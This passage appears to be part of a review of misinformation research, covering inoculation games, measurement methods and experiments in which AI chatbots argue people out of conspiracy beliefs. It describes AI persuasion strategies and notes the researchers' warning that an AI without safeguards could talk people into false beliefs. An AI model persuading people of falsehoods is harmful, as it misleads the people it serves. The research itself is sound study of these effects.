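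An independent replication supports the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of Canadian undergraduates each run a version of an earlier experiment, with more true tweets than the original. Across 353 participants, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations after the game, and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. Discrimination between true and false tweets did not change, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one.

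It is less clear why players become more suspicious. The game may remind them that people lie, or they may learn to recognise manipulative techniques and then see them everywhere, including in true stories. Signal detection can't distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same hits and false alarms. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also mention that most of the tests contained far more false headlines than true ones, so participants may have worked out that "fake" was usually the right answer. But the Tetris players took the same tests and shifted less, so this probably doesn't fully explain the increase in suspicion.

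The games' developers have replied in two ways. First, they tried to improve the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including the developers Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, had 191 people play Bad News and then rate twelve posts. After each rating, half of them learned whether the post was real or fake and which manipulative technique it used, if any. A week later, relative to people who had only played the game, the feedback group had lowered their ratings of false posts by about half a standard deviation and raised their ratings of real ones by about a full standard deviation. A gain in discrimination should produce both changes. In a second experiment, all three kinds of feedback tested raised ratings of real posts, and two clearly lowered ratings of false ones.

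The delayed test contained only three real posts, and participants had already rated all of its posts once, before the game. In the first experiment, people got positive feedback only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which may have taught them to answer more emphatically. Nobody received the feedback without the game, so the experiments can't show whether the game contributed anything. Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the live online games, where they compared players from different weeks instead of assigning them at random. Seabrooke and colleagues call the resulting gains in discrimination negligible. The figures they list, between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, come from three of these live surveys. The effects in the randomised experiments were larger.

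Feedback doesn't always help, either. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) gave some of their 282 participants practice on true and fake headlines with feedback, while others played Bad News or did neither. They detected no difference in how well the groups told true headlines from fake ones. Still, the results of Leder and colleagues give designers of correction dialogues a reason to include true claims in the practice, because a person who discusses only false claims with an AI never finds out when their suspicion was misplaced.

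The developers also replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments on games and short videos, with 37,025 participants. They found that both formats consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

In his commentary on the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says this moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He is still concerned that all the data come from one extended research group. If its experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to identify, adding more of them does not remove it. The findings on discrimination may conflict less than they seem to, since an analysis of 37,000 people can detect a small gain that the 2023 reanalysis was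 too imprecise to rule out. The findings on bias do conflict, and more independent data would help resolve the conflict.

An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found an unusually large gain in discrimination after the game Bad News (0.45 standard deviations), but the researchers did not rotate the two sets of headlines, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and rotated the sets. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier gain, because even the participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve. The new study had no comparison group and only two true headlines in each test.

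Other ways of fighting misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. In survey experiments published in 2024, researchers showed about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a fact-check, media literacy tips, news coverage about misinformation, or none of these. Almost all the materials lowered belief in false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of them also lowered belief in true ones. In Hong Kong the effects were in similar directions but were not significant. But among Americans, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. All the American effects had disappeared a week later. Stafford counts these experiments as independent evidence against inoculation, but their participants did not play an inoculation game.

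A single bias score can also hide a political leaning. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate the general tendency to answer "true" or "false" from myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. After a dialogue, a person could be more suspicious of the other party's claims and more trusting of their own party's, while their overall bias score, c, stays the same. Researchers can detect this only if the test includes true and false claims that favour each side.

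### Ratings, confidence and behaviour

Researchers also have to choose between belief ratings and accuracy. A rating from 0 to 100 measures how strongly someone believes a headline, so when the woman's rating of the hospital headline falls from 80 to 20, it shows both that she changed her mind and by how much. Accuracy, which Trattner uses to define the ETE, records only whether the answer falls on the right side of a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, a drop from 95 to 55 on a false headline counts as no improvement, while a drop from 51 to 49 counts as a full success. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Ratings contain more information and allow an ROC analysis, but two people who are equally sure may pick different numbers, and training can change how people use the scale.

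Confidence is separate from belief, because a person can be very sure and wrong. Trattner recommends asking people for the probability that their own answer is correct and scoring it with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − Y)², where p is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while someone who is 60 percent sure and wrong scores 0.36. A person who can't judge a headline and knows it will therefore score better than one who is confident and wrong. A slider running from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't work here, because its midpoint has no known probability.

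Asking people whether they would share a headline gives some indication of what might spread. But people may pass on a story they doubt because it is funny, or keep quiet about one they believe. Sharing intentions are therefore a weak measure of skill. They can also mislead in the same way as the proportion of falsehoods caught, since a person who shares nothing will never share a falsehood. Measuring actual sharing is more realistic than asking about intentions, but much harder. In a field experiment on Twitter/X, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, estimated that only about 7.5 percent of the people they targeted had seen the intervention. The results also depended on the statistical method and on whether the analysis covered the following hour or the following day.

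Logs of what people do during a test (their searches, the pages they open, any lateral reading) are the best evidence of whether they have learned a method of checking. But Trattner warns that choosing among sources supplied by researchers is not equivalent to checking on the open web. Someone can also check diligently and still reach the wrong answer, so researchers need to measure discrimination as well as log behavior.

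Asking people whether they have learned anything is the easiest measure, but it is weak evidence. Unless they have taken a test and seen the results, they judge mostly by how the session felt, and a fluent conversation can feel instructive even if it teaches them nothing. In both randomised experiments by Leder and colleagues, people who received feedback became better at spotting fake news but rated their own ability no higher than people who received none. People can also report learning more when they perform worse. Jaidka and colleagues describe an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India, some of whom got political information from a chatbot while others read the same content as a list. The chatbot users reported more confidence and larger gains in knowledge, but did worse at telling true claims from false ones.

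## The case that AI dialogues change minds through evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed that debunking so often fails because most believers have never met good counterevidence aimed at their own reasons, and that many would change their minds if they did. This is a simpler explanation than the one held by many psychologists, who have thought it nearly pointless to argue with people who believe conspiracy theories. In their view, such beliefs satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being special, and people who want to believe something will find ways to dismiss the evidence against it. If the paper is right, a person who gives up a belief after a correction dialogue is responding reasonably to the evidence, not merely complying with an AI.

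Debunkers rarely have the right evidence to hand, because people believe the same theory for different reasons. One person doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave, and needs to hear that a rod along the top edge held it out. Another thinks the photographs look staged, and the rod doesn't address that. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, covers 112 participants who discussed the "Great Replacement", a theory about a Jewish plot to replace white Christians. Of all the claims made in support of the theory, 60 percent were each made by only one participant. As Rand explained to MIT Sloan, someone who has not heard a believer's particular arguments won't be prepared to rebut them. No leaflet could answer so many different claims, but a large language model is trained on enough text to attempt a reply to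 almost any of them.

### The 2024 study

Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Costello and colleagues analysed only participants who had named an actual conspiracy theory, accepted the summary as accurate and rated it at 50 or more.

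Everyone then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo on a randomly assigned topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. In the treatment group, the AI was given the person's reasons and rating and told to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. In the control group, it discussed American health care, firefighters or the merits of cats and dogs. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again.

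Because the researchers selected people with high ratings, some had probably rated their theory higher than they usually would, and their second rating would tend to fall whatever happened in between. This regression to the mean would exaggerate the effect of the dialogue, but comparison with the control group, which had an unrelated chat, removes it.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, with 1,553 people, the difference was 12.3 points. In *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello told Bittel that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they rechecked all their data.

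Most people did not abandon their theory, however. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the treatment group ended below 50, meaning they thought their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4 points).

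The researchers asked participants in the first experiment to rate their sentence again after ten days and after two months. Belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month retest, with an interval from about −2.2 to 2.3, which rules out much of a return to the original ratings. About 16 percent of people missed the ten-day retest and 32 percent missed the later one, but dropout alone could not have produced the result. If the effect was still about 17 points among those who came back at two months, the average would be about 11 points even if everyone else had returned to their original rating.

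Costello and colleagues take this durability as a sign that people thought the arguments through. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as the speaker's identity or an emotional appeal. Changes made through the central route tend to last longer. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, since someone could also remember for two months that an AI had called their theory false.

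The view also requires the AI's evidence to be sound. A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the main kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. The set was a small sample of the thousands of conversations, but it gave no sign that the AI persuaded people with made-up claims.

A few participants (1.2 percent) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. On average their belief did not fall, which is what one would expect if people respond to evidence. But there were fewer than 30 of them, and the AI may not have argued hard against something true. Costello and colleagues warn that an AI without safeguards might talk people into false beliefs.

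The 2024 study could not establish why the conversations worked. The researchers acknowledged that every conversation was different and mixed arguments with social cues. The AI was patient and fluent, often wrote hundreds of words at a time, and may have seemed more neutral than a human opponent.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time and randomly assigning people to the versions. If belief falls just as much without a feature, the effect does not depend on it, but if belief falls much less, that feature or something removed along with it contributed to the effect.

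In Study 1, 1,290 American conspiracy believers each talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the dialogue. The last column of the table compares each version with the standard one after adjusting for people's starting belief, so its figures differ slightly from a plain subtraction. A minus sign means a smaller fall in belief. The range in brackets has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference, according to the researchers' statistical model.

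| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI tries to persuade, as in 2024 | 10.9 | |
| Inform only | The AI sets out the evidence and has no instruction to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Short replies | The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Open aim | People learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
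| Debate | People learn that they will be debating the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| General statement | The sentence people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Early rating | People rate their belief before writing about their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |
| No facts | The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the version without facts clearly did worse. Its effect may be smaller than 3.8 points, because Study 1 had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so it couldn't measure how much belief would have fallen anyway.

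The general statement and the early rating test whether the effect comes from how researchers measure belief. The sentence people rate often includes evidence they gave, so they could lower their rating after conceding a detail while still believing the theory. But belief fell just as much when the sentence left that evidence out. Writing at length about the evidence might also distort the first rating, but moving that rating earlier made no detectable difference.

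In these comparisons, Costello and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Openly announcing the AI's aim could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points or increased it by up to 2. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. For these versions, the data fit "no difference" about four to nine times better than a difference. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a large effect does not require apparent neutrality, a friendly framing or long replies, though any of them might still contribute a few points.

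Removing features one at a time can also hide their importance if one can substitute for another. A friendly framing and an apparently neutral AI might each be enough to keep people listening, and the effect might shrink only if both were removed. The researchers did not remove features in combination, so they can't rule this out.

Study 2 tested whether the conversation was necessary, using a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A third group read a single message that the AI had written in answer to their stated reasons, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After adjustment, the single message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. The back-and-forth may therefore add something, but most of the effect seems to come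 from one reply that addresses the person's reasons.

### Trusting the verdict and trusting the evidence

In the version without facts, the AI still made clear, as required, that it thought the theory was false, but then it mostly used stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

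This is the best evidence against the idea that people adopt whatever verdict an AI gives. The AI gave the same verdict with and without facts, so people who were only deferring to it should have shifted their beliefs by a similar amount in both versions.

The comparison also counts against rapport as the main cause. Costello and colleagues had another language model rate the AI's opening messages for rapport and other strategies. Without facts, the AI built as much rapport as in the standard dialogue, but most of the effect disappeared. When instructed only to inform, it built much less rapport, but the effect was no smaller. Across conversations, belief also fell further when the opening message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. This last result is only a correlation, and a reference to expert consensus may persuade people either as evidence or as an appeal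 to authority.

As with the hospital photograph, people may also be taking the AI's word for the evidence. In one conversation, the AI cited a government institute for the claim that steel had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C, and exact figures like this make the AI sound knowledgeable. The ban on facts removed the figures, the sources, the reasoning and this impression of expertise all at once. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying each part separately. Until someone does, the experiment supports the claim that people need reasons to change their minds, but doesn't show how well they judge those reasons.

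Trust in AI makes some difference. When the researchers pooled Study 2 with the two experiments from 2024, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the comparable control group. *Just the Facts* therefore suggests that trust may help but isn't required. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of conversations about economic misconceptions, likewise indicates that people's view of the source affects how much it can persuade them.

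One result fits the evidence-based view less well. If believers hold on to their theories because they have never seen good counterevidence, people who have already heard many counterarguments should have less to learn and change less. In Study 2, they changed about as much as everyone else. But the researchers asked only whether people had heard many arguments and talked to people who disagreed, and the objections they heard may have had little in common with the AI's.

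### When people think they are talking to a human

Another way to test whether people defer to AI is to conceal from some of them that they are talking to one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a dubious belief with GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". The label made no detectable difference.

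Of the participants who thought they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described the expert in ways that showed they believed it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. However, the label "expert" is an awkward choice because people may defer to an expert too. Two equally authoritative sources could have equal effects even if nobody weighed the arguments.

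*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used less authoritative labels. Its 554 British and American participants, selected for negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, believed conspiracy theories about the pandemic. Some thought they were debating an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of them an obvious authority on viruses. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human labels, while it rose slightly after an unrelated chat.

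The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, which may explain the difference. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, so those who remained under the human labels may have been unusually trusting. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with Boissin and colleagues' conclusion that the messenger hardly matters. It fits even less well with the idea that correction dialogues work because people defer to AI, since the AI label seems to have made the dialogues less effective.

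Boissin and colleagues also included 449 people whose belief was dubious but not a conspiracy theory, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their belief fell by about 5 points, compared with 10 for the conspiracy believers. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, Rand suggests that conspiracy theories are especially vulnerable to evidence because most of them are so implausible, which could explain the difference. If so, experiments on conspiracy theories may overstate how much the same kind of dialogue would reduce belief in a plausible false headline.

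### Antisemitic and election-fraud beliefs

Beliefs tied to prejudice or party loyalty are a harder test. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. A dialogue with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, about the same effect as in the 2024 study.

A third group had the unrelated chat and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message makes the desired answer plain, so anyone who lowers a rating just to please the researchers should do so after reading it too. The dialogue still lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the message did. Together, the two comparisons imply that the message alone lowered belief by about 4 points, which suggests that deference or a wish to please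 played some part, though a much smaller one than the arguments.

The effect faded more than in 2024. Of the 1,224 participants, 896 returned after about five weeks, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the original effect remained. In the dialogue group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and was 70.3 at the retest, so about 80 percent of the initial drop remained. The estimated effect is lower mainly because belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so a study without a control group would have reported much better retention.

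Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found much smaller effects in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), a study of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In the second of two experiments, a factual dialogue lowered people's confidence in their fraud claim by 4.4 points more than a chat about cats and dogs. The reduction was 10.6 points among people with similar beliefs in the 2024 study. The researchers ran the new experiments before the 2024 election, when the subject may have been unusually sensitive, but they did not test whether this explained the smaller effects.

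In another version of this experiment, the AI said the claim was false without giving facts or reasons. This had no effect on people's confidence in their own claim, as the evidence-based view predicts. Belief in the broader claim that fraud had changed the outcome of the election fell by 3.6 points after the factual dialogue and by 2.3 after the version without facts, a gap well within the margin of error. In the sample the researchers had specified in advance, the version without facts did slightly better, lowering belief by 3.3 points against 2.8. So the facts mattered for the particular claim the AI rebutted, but the experiment does not show that they mattered for the larger belief behind it.

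### A corrected belief and the next claim

These experiments support the evidence-based view fairly well. People change their minds much more when the AI gives them reasons, and they do so even when they distrust AI or think they are talking to a student. This is good evidence that they aren't merely complying, and some evidence that many of them learned something about the theory they had believed.

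But the main measurement in each study is a second rating of a belief that the AI has just argued against. Readers of the single message in *Just the Facts* lowered their belief by nearly 12 points without having to look for evidence themselves or decide how to check a claim. In the 2024 study, belief in some conspiracy theories that were not discussed also fell a little, but participants did not have to sort unfamiliar true claims from false ones.

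According to Bittel, some teachers already use DebunkBot, the researchers' chatbot, in lessons on critical thinking, and Costello recommends it as a "critical thinking aid". It may well be one, but evidence that facts changed a belief does not show that anyone gained a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) agrees that these dialogues persuade through counterevidence, but reports that they built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

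## The case that AI dialogues correct claims without building skill

When an AI explains why a headline is false, it does the checking that the reader would otherwise have to do. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* that this is why people judge news better while they have the AI but no better once it is gone. They adapted their chatbot's instructions from the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, but they doubt that people convinced by evidence learn how to find such evidence themselves.

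To judge a headline without help, a reader has to suspect that something is off, choose a check, carry it out and interpret the result. In a correction dialogue, the AI can do all of this, and the reader only has to follow the explanation. A clear, honest and well-sourced explanation is the easiest to follow, so the qualities that make a dialogue persuasive may also remove the need to practise. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Pattie Maes, the study's senior author, warns that people who let an AI do their thinking won't get better at the kind of problem they hand over.

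One participant in the study, for example, rated a fake news item about the World Economic Forum in Davos as fake with 60 percent confidence. The participant then asked the AI who heads the Forum, why he founded it and whether it has a political motive. After the AI answered each question, the participant's confidence rose to 75 percent. The rating had improved, but neither the participant nor the AI had examined the picture or looked for the story elsewhere.

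The paper makes two claims that need different evidence. The modest claim is that people who practise with an AI don't get better at judging news on their own, and showing that they failed to improve is enough to support it. The stronger claim, made in the abstract, is that AI help "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities". This also requires evidence that people got worse and that the AI was the cause.

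### A month of dialogues

The team had already run a smaller study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025). In a single session, 80 people rated four pairs of headlines and images, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. Their accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 percent. They then judged four new pairs alone and got about 60 percent right, as they had at the start. The team thought longer exposure might produce some learning and tested this in the month-long study.

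For that study they recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Each attended three sessions of about 40 minutes, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. A session had three parts:

- Participants judged four news items alone, each a headline with an image, and said how confident they were. Two items were real and two were fake.
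- They discussed the same four items with GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds each, and rated them again.
- They judged four new items alone. In the later sessions they also judged two items from the session before, as a test of memory.

Before replying, the AI received the results of a Google search for the headline. It reinforced the participant's judgement if it was correct and argued against it if it was wrong. The AI was also told that the user was "not able to look up information or read your sources". Participants exchanged an average of more than 100 pairs of messages with the AI over the month, but the AI did the searching.

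The table gives the main results in percentage points. The figures for fake and real items, and the last three intervals, are calculated from the paper's trends and standard errors.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed items, after the dialogue against before it (average of three sessions) | +21.3 | |
| New items before AI use, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
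| New items straight after AI use, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 | about −24 to −7 |
| Fake items only, straight after AI use | −25.8 | about −37 to −15 |
| Real items only, straight after AI use | −3.0 | about −15 to +9 |

The gain with the AI was 22.4 points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. Rani and colleagues suggest that the AI's persuasive effect may have grown over time. But participants started from a lower level in week 4, so the AI had more to correct. Their accuracy with the AI, calculated by adding the gain to that starting level, was about three points lower than in week 0.

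The second and third rows both measure unaided judgement, at different times. The new items at the start of weeks 2 and 4 were a delayed test, because participants had not talked to the AI for two weeks. The items at the end of each session were an immediate test, taken minutes after four dialogues. The large decline is on the immediate test. It is a fall of 15 points from how participants did after their first set of dialogues, although MIT News describes it as "compared to before the study started". On the delayed test, which is closer to what people usually mean by a lasting skill, the estimated fall is less than half as large and could be due to chance.

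### Agreeing more and feeling taught

Rani and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs that participants had come to depend on the AI. The rate of words and phrases that suggest agreement rose among participants from 23.0 percent in week 0 to 28.5 percent in week 4. The rate of phrases that suggest independent thinking, such as "I think" and "maybe", stayed at around 7 percent. The researchers interpret this as a gradual shift from inquiry to uncritical acceptance.

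The counts are weak evidence for that. The agreement list includes "yes", "ok" and "sure", and the AI often ended its messages by asking whether its answer had helped. One participant doubted a real photograph of voters in Kyrgyzstan because the soldiers made the scene look staged. Near the end of a long exchange, the AI explained that the country is a democracy and asked whether this clarified things. The participant answered "Yes", which a keyword count would include as agreement. Participants also questioned the AI a little more often in week 4 than in week 0 (17.6 against 15.6 percent), although the rate was even higher in week 2.

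Even a real rise in agreement with the AI may mean that people judged it well. The researchers drew 55 items at random from a public dataset and removed the six that their system misclassified, leaving 49 on which the AI's verdict in testing was always correct. The study was designed to exclude bad advice, so it is unknown whether people would have resisted it. The 21-point gain is also probably larger than the same chatbot would have produced on all 55 items, including the six it misclassified.

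The researchers also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to tell true from false, and sorted them by how their answers changed. The largest group, 18 of the 67, began sceptical but came to think they were learning. One complained in week 0 that the AI cited no sources, but by week 4 said they had learned to cross-check a story against several credible outlets. Another 14, whom the researchers call "Dependency Developers", described themselves as increasingly passive. One said the AI had stressed checking several sources but "did this for me".

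The paper reports that the 18 felt they were improving while they were actually getting worse, but the decline it measured is an average for all 67 participants, and with four new items per session it would be hard to tell whether any one person had declined. There is better evidence elsewhere that people judge their own learning badly. The groups also overlap. The paper uses nearly the same quotation from one participant, who said that the AI "did this for me", as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

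The participant who learned to cross-check stories may have learned something that the test couldn't detect, because cross-checking requires a search and wouldn't help someone who judged the test items just by looking at them. The AI also depended on searching. In a small trial before the study, it classified every item correctly when it had both the image and the search results, but with the image alone it got 43 percent right and refused to answer for 21 percent. If participants looked nothing up during the unaided tests, they faced a task that the AI also did badly, and its search results had prepared them poorly for it.

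### No group without the AI

Trattner points out that the study had no group without the AI, a limitation Rani and colleagues acknowledge. All 67 participants used the AI in every session, so anything else that changed between week 0 and week 4 could have lowered their scores.

The items may have differed between sessions. The paper describes the 49 items as "distributed across three study phases", which suggests that each session had its own set of about 16. A harder set in week 4 would have lowered accuracy even if participants' skill had not changed, and chance differences between such small sets can be large. Suppose that each set contained eight fakes and that people usually caught 70 percent of them, but that two especially convincing fakes in week 4 were caught by only 20 percent of people. Accuracy on fakes would fall by 12.5 points, about half of the decline in the table.

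The participants' effort may have changed too. The test after AI use came at the end of a session with four long conversations. Tiredness that was the same in every session can't explain a difference between sessions, but participants may have found the third session more tedious than the first. The last part was also longer in weeks 2 and 4, with six items instead of four. Participants were paid $8 per session and a $3 bonus for finishing all three, which gave them a reason to come back but no financial reason to look hard at the last few images. This fatigue would affect the end of a session more than the beginning, and the larger decline appeared at the end.

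A comparison group could also have made the AI look worse. People often improve a little by taking similar tests repeatedly. If participants who judged the same items on the same days without an AI had gained five points, the AI group's 6.8-point fall would have left it about 12 points behind. If they had fallen by 15 points as well, the AI would not have caused the decline. Experiments in which people lose access to an AI in other tasks, such as solving fraction problems, make some harm plausible, but they don't show how much of this decline the AI caused.

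The data may include a second group of people who did something different. The paper reports 4,536 ratings, but 67 people who each rated four items three times in each of three sessions would have produced 2,412. The code repository for the study, *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, contains a script for a "two-condition comparison" as well as the analysis of the "persuasive condition" that the paper reports. The repository doesn't explain what the other condition was.

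Rani and colleagues also list as limitations the small number of items, the concentration on American and British participants, and the study's length. A month is too short to show whether any decline would continue or whether people would recover after they stopped using the AI.

### What 67 people and four items can show

A rough calculation shows how precise the results can be. In each session, 67 people judged four new items alone, which makes 268 judgements. If about 60 percent are correct, the standard error of that percentage is

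√(0.6 × 0.4 / 268) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points. The difference between two sessions has a standard error √2 times as large, about 4.2 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the estimate. This is close to the interval that the researchers report for the change before AI use. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, they would have needed a true change of about 12 points. They could easily have missed a real gain or loss of six points.

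The delayed test is still informative, and it provides the study's best evidence for the modest claim. Its interval runs from −15.3 to +1.7, so it allows for a substantial loss, a small loss or no change, but hardly any gain. If the week 4 items were no harder than the week 0 items, an improvement of more than about two points is unlikely.

The results are also weak evidence that the dialogues themselves impair the judgements that follow them. The decline in accuracy was statistically significant after AI use but not before it, but the two declines differ by only 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6. The confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −20 to +4, so the two declines could be the same size.

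The decline after AI use is too large to attribute to random variation in individual answers (p < 0.001). The paper supports it with two tests, a linear trend over the three sessions and a comparison of week 4 with week 0, but these are equivalent and should count as one. Both ignore variation in item difficulty. If difficulty had a standard deviation of 20 points across items and each session used a different set of 16, the difference in average difficulty between two sets would have a standard error of about 7 points. Allowing for this would widen the 95 percent interval to about 16 points either side of the estimate, and the 15.3-point decline would no longer be clearly distinguishable from zero.

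### Why only the fakes?

After AI use, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and hardly at all on real ones. Rani and colleagues suggest that once participants learned to trust the AI to verify news, they stopped scrutinising suspicious items themselves.

Response bias alone seems unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy on fakes. If participants had only become readier to answer "real", without getting worse at telling real from fake, their accuracy on real items should have risen. Under the signal detection model described earlier, if accuracy started at 70 percent on both kinds of item and bias alone lowered it to 44 percent on fakes, it should have risen by about 18 points on real items, to 88 percent. The estimated change on real items was a fall of 3 points, and the interval extends only to a rise of 9.

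In week 4, participants were probably worse at telling these particular fakes from real items, and they may also have shifted somewhat towards answering "real". That shift alone could still explain the results if participants had started with a very high score on real items. From 90 percent, they could have gained only about 7 or 8 points, which is inside the interval. But a start that high seems unlikely, because people in the team's earlier study got only about 60 percent right without help.

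Growing dependence on the AI could produce this pattern, but so could boredom, since people who stop looking closely at hands and lighting will miss fakes and still accept most real pictures. Harder fakes in week 4 would produce it most directly, by lowering accuracy on fakes without changing accuracy on real pictures. A decline concentrated on fakes therefore makes a pure change in bias less likely, but it does little to show that the AI caused the decline.

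Each person judged only two new fakes in the unaided part of a session, so their score on fakes could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and we can learn very little about individuals from the results.

### Asking and telling

The researchers think some AI dialogue can help people learn. In MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, people tended to do worse alone after conversations in which the AI gave the answer away, and better after conversations in which it guided them through the reasoning. Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while AIs that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. He called the choice between them "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

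The evidence for this comes from an exploratory analysis. The researchers used a language model to label conversations for 21 strategies, such as asking about flaws in the image or playing devil's advocate. They correlated each strategy that appeared often enough with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", correlated with slightly lower accuracy while people were using the AI (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (r = 0.29). Repeated follow-up questions showed a similar but weaker pattern.

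These correlations are very imprecise. Judging by the percentages in the paper, they come from 48 cases, but the study had 67 participants and about 800 dialogues, and the paper doesn't explain what the 48 cases were. Guiding questions occurred in 40 of them, so the apparent benefit of these questions depends on a comparison with only eight cases. With 48 cases, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.53. When researchers examine ten or more strategies, at least one correlation of that size is quite likely to appear by chance.

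Another result suggests caution. Asking people how confident they were had the strongest correlation with later accuracy, and it was negative (r = −0.42). But every participant had to rate their confidence on every item anyway, so it's hard to see how being asked again in conversation could lower accuracy so much.

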